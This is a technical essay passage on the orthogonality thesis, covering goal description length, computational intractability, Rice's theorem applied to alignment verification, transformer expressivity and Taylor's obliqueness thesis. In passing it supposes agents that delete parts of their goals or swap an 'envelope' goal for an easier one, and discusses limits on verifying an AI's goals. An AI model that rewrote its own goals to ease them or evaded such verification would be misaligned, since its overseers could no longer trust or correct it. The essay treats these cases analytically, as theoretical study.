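Suppose the intelligent part takes 1,000,000 bits, the connecting code takes 1,000, and a self-contained definition of the paperclip goal takes 50,000. The equation then gives a total of 1,051,000 bits for the agent. But an intelligent part that can predict what happens in a factory must already represent wire, steel and shape. If 45,000 bits of the definition repeat that material, the goal can refer to it instead, and the agent shrinks to about 1,006,000 bits. A goal of the same length that shared nothing with the intelligent part would still add the full 50,000 bits.

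The equation holds only if the intelligent part and the goal share no information. If they do share information, the goal adds only the number of bits needed to specify it to someone who already has the intelligent part. Some pairings of mind and goal therefore take fewer bits than others. For example, a mind that does most of its reasoning in a certain kind of mathematics can store goals stated in that mathematics with few additional bits.

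But shared information can only make the agent shorter than the equation predicts. If the intelligent part accepts a goal from outside, as the four-room planner does, a designer can always write that part and the goal separately and connect them, so no agent has to be longer than the two combined. A shorter agent is consistent with Arbital's wording, which rules out only extra difficulty.

The discount matters for judging which agents are likely. If a search for agents favoured short programs as strongly as AIXI's formula does, saving 45,000 bits would multiply an agent's weight by 2^45,000.

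*Orthogonality is expensive* points out that, although the equation doesn't show it, an agent that has to be ready for any goal must learn and keep information irrelevant to its present one. The original deep Q-learning systems, which learned to play video games from the score, learned only what mattered for their reward. So an agent built for one easy goal can be a much shorter program than a general intelligence with the same goal attached. The difference is probably smaller for an open-ended goal, since an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible can use physics, economics and most other knowledge.

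### A billionth of the memory

In the comments on Arbital, Christiano suggested how a complicated goal might make an agent less efficient. He imagined a system that devotes only 0.0000001% of its storage and internal communication to the content of its goal. On the laptop this would be 128 bits, enough for 16 characters. That little information can steer the system's large decisions, but it can't separately adjust billions of small operations. Those operations, such as sorting data or moving a robot's arm, work much the same way whatever the goal is.

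This is harmless if small operations work equally well for every goal. Ordinary software suggests that many do, since a bank and a hospital can use the same sorting routine. But Christiano thought that below some scale a system's behaviour might have to be fitted to its goal. More of the system would then have to carry information about the goal, and an agent with a complex goal would have to do at least slightly more work than one with a simple goal. He offered this as one of several ways orthogonality might fail, and thought it mattered more that nobody really knew how such systems would work.

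He also described how an agent could have a complex goal without storing it. The goal can be "whatever is written in the envelope over there". The agent then stores only directions to the envelope, which can be much shorter than the contents. Forty bits are enough to pick out one document from a trillion.

Something still has to store the envelope's contents, and the universe has no room for a typical goal over 300 lamps, so this device doesn't help with such goals. The agent also has to fetch the contents whenever a decision depends on them. The directions must refer to the letter that is in the envelope now, or the agent could replace it with one that sets an easier goal.

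Christiano himself cautioned that even the simplest directions might be longer than the simplest goals. The goal of lighting the left lamp, for example, needs one wire and no gates, while directions need some memory to hold them and a circuit to read them. Agents with very simple goals would then keep a small advantage.

Christiano didn't think a small disadvantage would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete, the more productive one takes over the world, and productivity typically varies at random by a factor of about two. A project with a 5% handicap still wins about 48% of the time. He called a loss of this size regrettable but not catastrophic. He was more worried that people would carelessly argue that one approach was 10% as effective as another when it was really 0.0001% as effective.

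### Deleting part of a goal

An agent may also decide that part of its goal isn't worth storing. Bostrom includes this among the reasons an agent might change its final goals. If storing or processing part of a utility function takes a lot of resources compared with the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has an instrumental reason to delete it.

Suppose the tea robot's utility function has a long section about tea served during a solar eclipse. Storing and searching the section slows the robot down, so it serves one fewer cup of tea a year. Each year the section has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing what the robot does, an improvement worth 20 cups. On average, then, the robot gains 0.02 cups a year from the section and loses 1. Judged by its present goal, which still includes eclipses, the robot does better if it deletes the section.

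Far fewer gates are needed when only a few situations matter. Jukna reports that if only N of the possible inputs matter and any answer will do for the rest, about N / log2 N gates are enough, plus a fixed multiple of n. For an agent with a random goal over 300 lamps that only had to judge a billion patterns, about 33 million gates would be enough, instead of 10^87. But someone would have to know in advance which billion patterns would come up, and the agent would no longer have a definite view about the others.

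Storage demands push agents towards shorter goals but don't prevent them from starting with long ones. The push is weak where storage is plentiful, since the robot could move the section to a spare disk and consult it only when an eclipse was due.

### How many bits a new task takes

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured how much information it takes to adapt an existing language model to a particular task. They define a task by its possible inputs and outputs, the probability of each input, and a rule that scores outputs. A task's complexity at a given score is the length of the shortest program that achieves that score. If the program may use a pretrained model, one that has learned to predict large amounts of text, only the additional code and data count towards its length.

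No method can compute the length of the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues built programs and measured their lengths. Some programs contained a compressed prompt, others a compressed set of training examples or a small set of additional weights for the model. The measured lengths are upper limits, because shorter programs may exist, and they exclude standard software libraries.

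On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A program of 4,358 bits, or fewer than 550 characters of text, raised the largest, Olmo3 32B, to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, 3,992 bits raised the smaller Olmo3 7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a 100-point scale that measures overlap with human translations. The models needed slightly over ten million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, to reach their best scores at following instructions.

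Gaining the last few points could require a very large program. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion weights, reached its best maths score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B were trained further to answer questions and follow instructions, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that this further training included data for both the maths and the instruction tasks, which could partly explain why shorter programs were enough.

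These short programs depend on information that the model and the task share. When Vergara-Browne and colleagues started from an Olmo3 7B with random weights, no program they tried got more than 1.1% of the maths problems right, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. The 4,358 bits bring out an ability the model already has rather than teaching it arithmetic.

If each of Olmo3 32B's 32 billion weights takes 16 bits, the added program is about nine billionths of the model's size, not far from the share Christiano imagined. Yet it improves the model's answers to problems that take several steps of reasoning, so a tiny amount of information can steer detailed behaviour when the rest of the system already suits the task. Christiano was concerned with goals that the rest of the system doesn't already suit, and the experiment didn't test any of those.

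A task is only a partial stand-in for a final goal. Both involve a rule that scores results, but in these experiments the researchers supplied the rule, and the added program didn't have to contain it. A model can answer maths problems correctly without ranking outcomes or wanting its answers to be right. Each problem also ends with a single answer. By contrast, one of the definitions of AI agents collected in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) requires actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. A final goal also has to guide an agent in situations nobody foresaw, while a task's score covers only familiar kinds of input.

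The figures are good evidence that a few thousand bits can switch a capable system from one familiar job to another, but much weaker evidence about how many bits a final goal requires. A more direct test would measure how many bits it takes to make a pretrained agent pursue paperclips in many unfamiliar settings, including ones where nobody has asked it to.

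## Goals too costly to compute

A goal that takes one line to state can still require too much computation to pursue. An agent has to check how well an outcome meets the goal, find actions that lead to good outcomes, and remain an agent with that goal while it does so. Under the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, goals can differ hugely in how much computation the checking and finding take, but having the goal as one's own adds no further difficulty.

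Checking a solution can be easy even when finding one is hard, and the reverse can also be true. In the table, a "hash" is a 512-bit code that the standard function SHA512 calculates from a text.

| Goal | Checking an outcome | Finding actions |
|---|---|---|
| Light exactly one of two lamps | Four NAND gates | Compare four actions |
| Print a text whose hash is all zeros | A fraction of a second | No known method would ever finish |
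| Find 300 people in a social network who are all friends | Look up 44,850 pairs | No known method is much faster than trying every group |
| Print a program that never halts | No program can do it for every printout | Print "repeat forever" |

### Checking a goal

Suppose the lamp agent finds a card with a program written on it, and wants the left lamp lit exactly when that program, run on its own text, never prints "yes". Suppose also that someone has written a perfect checker, which reads any card and prints "yes" if the lamp should be lit and "no" if it should be dark.

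Now we copy the checker onto a card and run it on that card. If it prints "yes", the program on the card has printed "yes", so the lamp should be dark and the checker is wrong. If it prints "no", the program on the card never prints "yes", so the lamp should be lit and the checker is wrong again. So no perfect checker can exist. This is a version of the halting problem.

Someone who argues from universality can exclude this goal because it isn't computable, but a small change makes it computable while still requiring a very large number of steps. In the changed goal, the lamp should be lit exactly when the program on an n-bit card fails to print "yes" within 2^n steps. A checker can run the program, count the steps and stop at the limit. But no checker can always finish within 2^n steps, because copying it onto a card would produce the same contradiction. A checker also can't exceed the limit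 only on short cards, because anyone could pad its text with useless lines until the card was long.

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved the general result, the time hierarchy theorem, in 1965. For any computable time limit based on a question's length, there is a computable set of yes-or-no questions that no program can always answer within the limit. On a computer that performed 10^18 steps per second, using the full time limit for a 100-bit card would take about 40,000 years, and for a 200-bit card more than 10^34 years. The goal fits in a few lines of code, so storage isn't the problem.

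The theorem is about the hardest cards. Many cards are easy, such as one whose program begins by printing "yes", and an agent that met only easy cards would never notice the difficulty.

### Finding the actions

Yudkowsky's example on Arbital of a goal too hard to pursue is making the SHA512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal 0 as often as possible. Nobody could record that state, so an agent with this goal couldn't check whether it had succeeded. An agent that wanted to print a text with a hash of 0 could at least check any text immediately, but the only known way to find one is to keep trying different texts.

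Each text has about one chance in 10^154 of working. If every atom in the observable universe had tested 10^18 texts a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^115 texts would have been tested by now. If aliens offered us a fortune for a text that works, we wouldn't be able to give them one. By Arbital's test, the difficulty therefore lies in the goal itself and not in wanting it.

A program that succeeds almost certainly exists. There are so many possible texts that some of them should have a hash of 0, and a program with one of those stored inside it could print it immediately, without any skill at planning. But nobody could write that program without already having the text. So knowing that some program achieves a goal may not help anyone build it.

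Computer scientists have also worked out how the amount of computation needed for planning depends on what an agent can see. In a fully observed Markov decision problem, the agent always knows which state it is in, and the chances of each next state depend only on the present state and the action. The robot in the four rooms faced such a problem. If it had 100 steps instead of two, it would have 2^100 sequences of doors to choose from, but it wouldn't need to compare them. It could work out the best score from each room with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on. That takes 800 small sums (4 rooms × 2 doors × 100 steps).

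Programs can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. But that size includes every state, and a building with 300 lamps has 2^300 states.

Now suppose the building is dark and the robot can feel only whether a room is warm or cold. Its best action may depend on everything it has felt so far, and after 100 readings there are 2^100 possible histories. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a limited number of steps in such partially observed problems is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the program takes.

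Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the problem is undecidable if the number of steps is unlimited, meaning that no program can always tell whether some policy reaches the goal with more than a given probability. If an agent cares less and less about later rewards, however, a program can get as close as you like to the agent's best possible score by ignoring the distant future.

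These planning results apply to good and bad goals alike. A robot that can't tell where it is has trouble planning whether it wants to make paperclips or serve tea. Some goals, such as standing still, avoid this difficulty because they don't depend on where the robot is.

### Proved limits and conjectures

People who call a goal intractable usually mean that nobody has found a fast method, and much less often that somebody has proved there isn't one. The limits on the lamp cards and on unlimited planning in the dark are proved, but the difficulty of finding a text with a given SHA512 hash is a conjecture. Even the PSPACE result leaves a gap, because nobody has proved that some problems solvable with polynomial memory need more than polynomial time.

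The search for 300 mutual friends comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. A network with a billion members contains more than 10^2,000 groups of 300. The P versus NP problem is, roughly, whether every problem whose answers can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It is still open, and Fortnow doesn't expect AI to settle it soon.

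A limit is unconditional if its proof rests on no unproved assumption. Such proofs usually use a method like giving a checker its own description as input, which seldom works on problems that people already cared about. *Pushdown Reachability Requires $N^2$ Time on Multitape Turing Machines* (2026) reports that very few unconditional limits are known for problems in P, NP or even PSPACE. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) describes unconditional limits for general models of computation as far beyond current techniques.

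Limits are easier to prove for restricted machines. In November 2026 Anthropic published a computer-checked proof about the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that a circuit that can only add and multiply needs more operations to compute the permanent than any fixed power of the table's width. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, since an ordinary program can do more than add and multiply.

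Conjectured limits on computation can turn out to be false. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard hardness assumptions, one about finding three numbers that add up to zero and the other about finding the shortest routes between all points in a network. Computer scientists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard. Fischer (2026) points out in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the links between the problems are still correct. However, they are no longer evidence that the problems are hard.

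A third assumption was refuted in the same month. Suppose an agent has n switches and a list of conditions such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 9 is off, or switch 20 is on", and wants a setting that meets them all. This is the 3SAT problem. Any setting is quick to check, but there are 2^n of them. The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 was that the time needed to solve 3SAT grows at least as fast as 2^(εn) for some fixed fraction ε. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refute it, with an exponent that grows roughly as n log log n / √(log n). The paper proposes relying instead on a weaker assumption from 1990, which implies that the exponent can't fall to a lower power of n, such as n^0.99.

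*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3SAT problems with fewer than about 2^6000 switches, so they would not help an agent with 300. Similarly, a proof that a problem eventually becomes hard does not establish whether it is hard at the size an agent faces.

### Pursuing a hopeless goal

An agent can have an intractable goal and be bad at achieving it. The agent that wants a hash of 0 would have good reason to build faster computers and get more electricity, since each extra attempt slightly improves its chances. It might become an outstanding engineer and still never print a text with that hash.

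An agent can do quite well even at a goal that no program can check. When the card has no time limit, the agent can light the lamp, run the program on the card, and switch the lamp off if "yes" ever appears. The lamp is wrong only until the program prints "yes", and if that never happens, it is right from the start. The lamp therefore ends up in the correct state for every card, although in some cases the agent will never know that it has succeeded.

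"Any goal with any capability" is therefore ambiguous. If capability means general skill at predicting and planning, an intractable goal is not a counterexample, because an agent with the hash-finding goal could have as much of that skill as any other agent. If it means success at the agent's own goal, the claim is false, however intelligent the agent is. Arbital's version, in which agents are only as tractable as their goals, avoids the false reading.

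Intractable goals also make it harder to identify an agent's goals by Armstrong's method, which looks at what the agent brings about from different starting positions. The hash-finder never produces a hash of 0. An observer would see it testing texts and collecting computers, but an agent that enjoyed testing texts might do the same. The observer might have to examine the program to tell the two apart.

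### The price of keeping a goal

The strong form of the thesis could fail if keeping a given goal limited an agent's intelligence. In Arbital's hypothetical example, a paperclip maximizer can keep its goal only if some defect stops it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay wouldn't need the defect and could be much more intelligent. Yudkowsky intends the thesis to count as false in that case.

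Some theoretical designs can reason about their own future versions and keep whatever utility function a designer gives them. But according to the entry, the most recent of these designs in early 2017 needed computing time roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. If the time were exactly 2^(2^n), a statement of size 10 would take about 10^308 steps. The entry argues that anyone who expects all AIs to end up valuing sentient life must believe that such a design can be made efficient for protecting life but never for making paperclips.

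That asymmetry would be surprising, but nobody had an efficient version for either goal, so the entry couldn't show that the same shortcuts work for both. AIXItl, which takes 40 billion years per action, doesn't show this either.

In the comments, Christiano asked whether an "arbitrarily powerful" agent could be a stupid search running on an enormous computer, or had to be efficient as well. He thought only the efficient kind mattered for forecasting, because all physical agents have limited resources, and proofs that assume unlimited computing power don't cover them.

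An agent that always spends 5% of its computing steps on keeping its goal intact meets Yudkowsky's standard of 95% efficiency at every size, but never meets Christiano's standard of efficiency approaching 100%. An agent that spends a fixed 1,000 steps a second on this meets both standards once it is large enough, because those steps are a tenth of its work at 10,000 steps a second but only a millionth at a billion.

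Christiano suggested two ways a constant share might arise. A powerful agent could contain many internal processes, some of which promote their own spread instead of the agent's goal, and restraining them might take constant effort. An agent that only wanted to expand its influence could let its character drift and avoid that effort. He also thought that some very useful algorithms might naturally pursue sensor readings, so that directing them towards anything else would always use some of the agent's resources. He did not estimate how likely either possibility was.

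His toy race gives an idea of the effect of such a loss. A project with a 5% handicap still has a 48% chance of winning. On a logarithmic scale, the handicap is about 0.05, while the random gap in productivity between the two projects has a standard deviation of about 0.98, so luck nearly always decides the race. On the same assumptions, a project at 50% efficiency would win about 24% of the time, and one at 10% efficiency about 1%.

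Christiano noted that the handicap matters more if luck averages out over time. If each project's result were the average of 100 independent draws, the project at 95% efficiency would win only about 30% of races. He still preferred researchers to aim for full parity, to guard against careless estimates, unless parity proved unattainable.

Neither man had measurements to cite. Yudkowsky's standard is much easier to meet, and it is enough if the worry is that a paperclip maximizer could compete at all. But it allows that some goals might require slightly more computation than others, which the strong form of the thesis, read literally, rules out.

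### Reading a goal off a program

Universality also limits what anyone can learn about an AI's goal from its program. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) states Rice's theorem of 1953 as the claim that every non-trivial property of programs' behaviour is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to goals. Suppose a testing program could determine whether any given program behaves like a paperclip maximizer. To find out whether some other program, M, ever halts, you could write an agent that runs M first and behaves like a paperclip maximizer if M halts. If M never halts, the agent never does anything. The tester's result for the agent would therefore show whether M halts. No program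 can determine that for every M, so no such tester can exist.

The proof works because an agent on a universal machine can contain any program M. So universality lets a computer run agents with many different goals, but it also rules out a general method for telling those agents apart.

The theorem still permits a lot in practice. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), which discusses whether anyone could recognise the functions that "intelligent moral machines" compute, warns against reading the theorem as a ban on settling particular cases. For example, anyone can identify the lamp agent's goal by looking at its four scoring gates. The theorem also permits a tester that sometimes answers "don't know".

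Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to a computer with a fixed amount of memory. Without outside input, such a computer must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so a tester could find out which by running it for long enough. But a laptop with 128 billion bits of memory has 2^128,000,000,000 possible states, so the test could take far longer than anyone could wait.

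Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to the question of whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of behaviour. In their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, they argue that developers should build a guarantee of good behaviour into an AI's architecture instead of trying to impose it on an arbitrary model afterwards. They would also require every AI to halt after a finite number of steps.

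A guarantee of halting isn't enough. Suppose an agent receives a number k and runs M for k steps. It then makes a paperclip if M has halted and serves a cup of tea if not, so it always stops. But it makes a paperclip for some k if and only if M halts, so no general test can determine whether agents like this one will ever make paperclips.

If a machine is guaranteed to halt, you can find out what it does with any one input by running it and waiting. If the list of inputs is finite, you can try them all, although 100 bits of input would require 2^100 runs. Any broader guarantee about the machine's behavior has to come from other features of its architecture. Requiring the machine to halt also excludes some goals, including Bostrom's example of calculating the digits of pi forever.

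### Finite agents in a universal world

In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) suppose that an agent's whole world is a universal machine and that the agent is a small part of it. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. The colours of a cell and its eight neighbours determine the cell's next colour. This simple rule is enough to simulate any Turing machine, so an agent could exist as a pattern in one finite patch of the grid.

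In Hutter's theory, AIXI and its world are both unlimited. In the grid, the world is still unlimited, but any agent inside it is finite. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the number of cells available for the agent's internal state limits its capacity, and that there are sequences of inputs and outputs the agent can't produce.

A lamp agent with three bits of memory, for example, has eight internal states. If its inputs never change, it must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat itself. It can't wait 1,000 steps and then press a switch for the first time. Ten bits would be enough for that, but not for some longer waits. The agent also sees only part of its world, so its planning problem is of the same general kind as the robot's in the dark building.

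Lewandowski and colleagues also give their agent an objective, called interactivity, that no program can compute in general. Interactivity is the description length of the agent's future behaviour minus the description length of that behaviour given the agent's past. An agent scores well if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past. For a finite agent, a program could in principle calculate the score by trying every candidate description, but this would take more resources than the agent has.

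The agent therefore pursues a stand-in goal. It looks for behaviour that creates a large gap between the errors of a predictor that keeps learning and those of a copy that has stopped. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this in a setting where the agent observed only its own actions. Agents with deep linear networks kept their scores up, and adding layers raised them considerably. Agents with a common type of nonlinear network collapsed and produced actions with no predictable pattern.

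Both types of network had the same objective, so the difference in their results came from the agent's design. The test was small and included no outside world. A high score on the stand-in also doesn't prove a high score on interactivity itself, which the agent cannot check.

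## Constraints that come from the program

Hardware that can run every program can also run programs whose goals and abilities depend on each other, so hardware neutrality does not rule such programs out. Many recent doubts about the orthogonality thesis concern these programs, especially neural networks, whose abilities and preferences come out of the same training.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

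Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. After the last layer, the transformer outputs one new token.

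A transformer's number of layers doesn't grow with the input, so a single pass resembles a circuit of fixed depth. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the resulting limits. If the network stores each number with a fixed number of bits, one pass can compute only functions in a class called AC0. These functions have circuits of fixed depth, built from NOT gates and from AND and OR gates with any number of inputs, and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. If the number of bits can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, the limit is a larger class called TC0, which adds gates that output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

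Suppose the lamp agent wants an odd number of lamps lit. For two lamps this is the XOR goal, which takes four NAND gates. But Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser showed in the early 1980s that no AC0 circuits compute the odd-number goal for rows of every length. No transformer with fixed precision can therefore score this goal in one pass for every number of lamps. A Turing machine can score it for any number of lamps with two states and six rules. The theorem doesn't exclude any particular number of lamps, since some network, perhaps a very large one, can score the goal for 300.

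The limit for networks with growing precision is less certain, because nobody has proved that TC0 leaves out any problem that a program can solve in polynomial time.

However, a language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, instead of answering in one pass. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input. The table shows how much this helps when the input has n tokens.

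| Tokens written before the answer | Precision | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None, or about log n | Fixed | Only functions in AC0 |
| None, or about log n | Grows as log n | Only functions in TC0 |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Grows as log n | Exactly the yes-or-no questions a program can answer in polynomial time |
| No limit | Grows as log n | Anything a Turing machine can compute |

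The result for a fixed power of n assumes a simplified form of attention that averages the positions with the highest score and ignores the rest.

In the proofs, the written tokens replace the tape. Each one records the Turing machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved at one step. To find the next symbol to read, the network adds up the moves so far, which gives the machine's position. It then finds the last step at which the machine was in that position and reads the symbol written at that step.

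Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove that longer chains are strictly more powerful, under the same assumptions about attention and precision. For example, transformers can answer some questions with about n^1.01 tokens of working that they can't answer with about n. The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem, which carries over to transformers because they and Turing machines can simulate each other with a known overhead. This gives a coarse gap between t steps and t^9, which Le and colleagues then narrow by padding the inputs with meaningless symbols. So a network may need a longer chain of thought to check some goals.

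### Universal under some prompt

These theorems allow a different network for each task. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single network of fixed size can compute any computable function, on inputs of any length, given a prompt for that function. The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes, and the network carries out its instructions one by one. Each instruction moves along a tape, writes a bit, jumps to another instruction depending on the current bit, or halts. A computation of t steps takes on the order of t log t tokens. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, unlimited output and the simplified attention, and Qiu and colleagues constructed the network instead of training it.

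Real models use softmax attention, which gives every position at least a little weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that these transformers are also universal when they use a chain of thought, though for arbitrary inputs the construction must encode relative positions. Precision can be very low if the running time is limited. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits for the attention weights grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of that limit. For 10^18 steps, that is about six bits times a constant.

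But a real model's precision doesn't increase with the length of its input. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer with fixed precision can't do arithmetic on expressions of every length, so it isn't universal. Unlimited precision doesn't fully solve the problem. In a network with L layers, changing one token of an n-token input (other than the last) changes the output scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. A network that has to prefer the right answer by some fixed margin must therefore fail on long enough inputs. Qiao and colleagues also show that if only a limited number of chains of thought count as acceptable, randomized training has probability zero of producing a network that is right on every input.

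This is consistent with the work of Qiu and colleagues, whose simplified attention can pick out one position however long the input is. It also matters less when the network is part of a larger system. Qiao and colleagues prove that fixed-precision transformers are universal when combined with an external memory and a loop that calls them repeatedly. They tested this on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. The model GLM4.5-air got 72.9% right in a single response and 83.4% when the loop let it do one operation at a time. At 30 operations, accuracy was 35 percentage points higher with the loop.

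Other researchers have turned existing models into universal machines by prompting them. They used a Lag system, which repeatedly reads the symbols at the front of a string, looks up a rule, adds one or two symbols at the end and moves forward. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) found one prompt that made Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system correctly. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same with a Llama 4 model and a table of 1,857 rules.

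Lewandowski and colleagues then tried networks with random, untrained weights. They trained only a code that translated the system's symbols into inputs for the network and its outputs back into symbols. Above a certain size, these networks applied all 1,857 rules too. If they are right, training makes a language model easier to program, because people can do it in ordinary language, but it isn't what makes the model universal. A sceptic could object that the trained code does much of the computation.

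An untrained network pursues no goals, yet it is universal in the same sense as Llama 4, so we can't infer a model's goals from its universality. The theorems guarantee that some prompt would make the network run a paperclip maximizer, but that prompt would have to contain the goal and the planner, and the network would only carry out the steps. How a trained model responds when asked to plan a factory depends on its weights, which the theorems don't describe.

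The limits on a single pass don't establish much about goals either, since a model can usually write more steps. But they do show that an architecture can affect which goals a network can evaluate. Arbital likewise warns that a particular architecture may restrict an agent's goals or let them shift as the agent becomes more intelligent.

### Taylor's obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor thinks such shifts are normal. She calls a part of an agent orthogonal if it is basically independent of intelligence, and diagonal if it converges to the same endpoint in all sufficiently intelligent agents. Defenders of orthogonality tend to picture values as orthogonal and beliefs as diagonal. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that real agents don't divide so neatly, because many of their parts change with intelligence without converging. She rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality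 thesis and the view that all agents end up with the same goals, but she accepts that something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible.

One of her arguments is that intelligence is linked to the consistency of an agent's preferences. Maximising expected utility in a complex world takes more computation than any real agent has, so limited agents start with preferences that don't fit any utility function. As they become smarter, the threat of money pumps pushes them towards preferences that do. The trinket traders show that the link isn't strict, since the circular trader and the consistent one each took one NAND gate, but an example with three trinkets is far simpler than a complex world. The bigger weakness is that consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants, since its preferences can be perfectly consistent whether it wants paperclips or tea.

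Taylor also uses mathematics in which you can move part of an agent's values into its beliefs. Suppose the tea robot has to set up indoors or in the garden, and it thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. A second robot thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about anything that happens in the rain.

| Robot | Chance of rain | Indoors (rain, dry) | Garden (rain, dry) | Expected value indoors | Expected value in garden |
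|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/2 | 6, 2 | 0, 10 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | 2/3 | 3, 2 | 0, 10 | 2⅔ | 3⅓ |

Both robots choose the garden. They would agree on every other choice too, because each of the second robot's expected values is two-thirds of the first's. In general, let w be a possible world and let e(w) be 1 if it rains there and 0 if not:

```
P'(w) = P(w) × (1 + e(w)) / N
U'(outcome in w) = U(outcome in w) / (1 + e(w))
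```

N is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1, here 1.5. When the second robot multiplies its probabilities by its utilities, the factor 1 + e(w) cancels. Its expected utility for each action is therefore the first robot's divided by N, so both robots rank the actions the same way.

Beliefs change as an agent gets smarter. Taylor argues that if an agent's behaviour doesn't determine where its beliefs end and its values begin, its values alone are unlikely to be independent of intelligence. She considers this weaker than the argument from consistency, because someone could reply that part of an agent's beliefs is fixed as well. Another reply is that her example shows that values are hard to infer, but not that they change as the agent gets smarter. An observer who sees only choices can't tell the robots apart, but a designer can read the utility table in the program. And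 both robots would still agree after hearing any weather forecast, because the evidence would multiply their probabilities by the same factors.

Her argument about concepts is harder to answer. An agent states its goal in terms of the things it believes exist, and those beliefs change as it learns. The four-room robot's tea table gives 5 points for the kitchen. If the robot discovers that its "kitchen" is really two rooms joined by a hatch, and only one has a kettle, the table doesn't settle whether both rooms are worth 5 points, or one, or neither.

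Translating the goal would be easy if the new picture only added detail to the old one, but relativity also changed Newton's concepts, and Taylor describes such changes as warping the old concepts. A programmer could tell the agent to choose the translation with the least warping, but would first have to decide how to measure warping. Taylor thinks this decision looks more like a preference than something an agent could get right by reasoning, and she knows of no satisfactory general solution. If there is none, a very intelligent agent's goal will depend partly on how it handled each change of concepts, and keeping the goal fixed may take work that Arbital's strong form doesn't allow for.

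Taylor models a limited reasoner with logical induction, a procedure in which programs bet on mathematical statements and a theorem prover settles the bets. The prover can never settle some statements. The procedure's probabilities for these can end up almost anywhere, but they shift in partly predictable ways as it reasons. This looks oblique to Taylor. One reader replied that a goal that depends on a statement nobody can settle is itself intractable, and that Arbital already makes an exception for such goals.

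Another reader asked why a limited agent's goals should have to be tractable, since people often want things they can't achieve. Taylor answered that she was thinking of agents that can't grasp a goal, such as an animal that can't do mathematics and so won't value mathematical beauty. A third reader thought that nothing she wrote refutes the weak form of the thesis. In this reader's view, for any consistent utility function stated in concepts that match reality closely enough, some path of learning should lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that function.

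Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, which is almost diagonal, though she said she wasn't sure what question she was answering. The third reader guessed 60 degrees.

### Selection against narrow goals

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, accepts Taylor's point and adds that the drift has a direction. It follows the philosopher Nick Land, who held that intelligence tends towards more intelligence. The essay argues that among agents that improve themselves and compete, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open should outlast those with narrow goals. It grants that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is logically possible, and it doesn't predict that intelligence will make agents kind.

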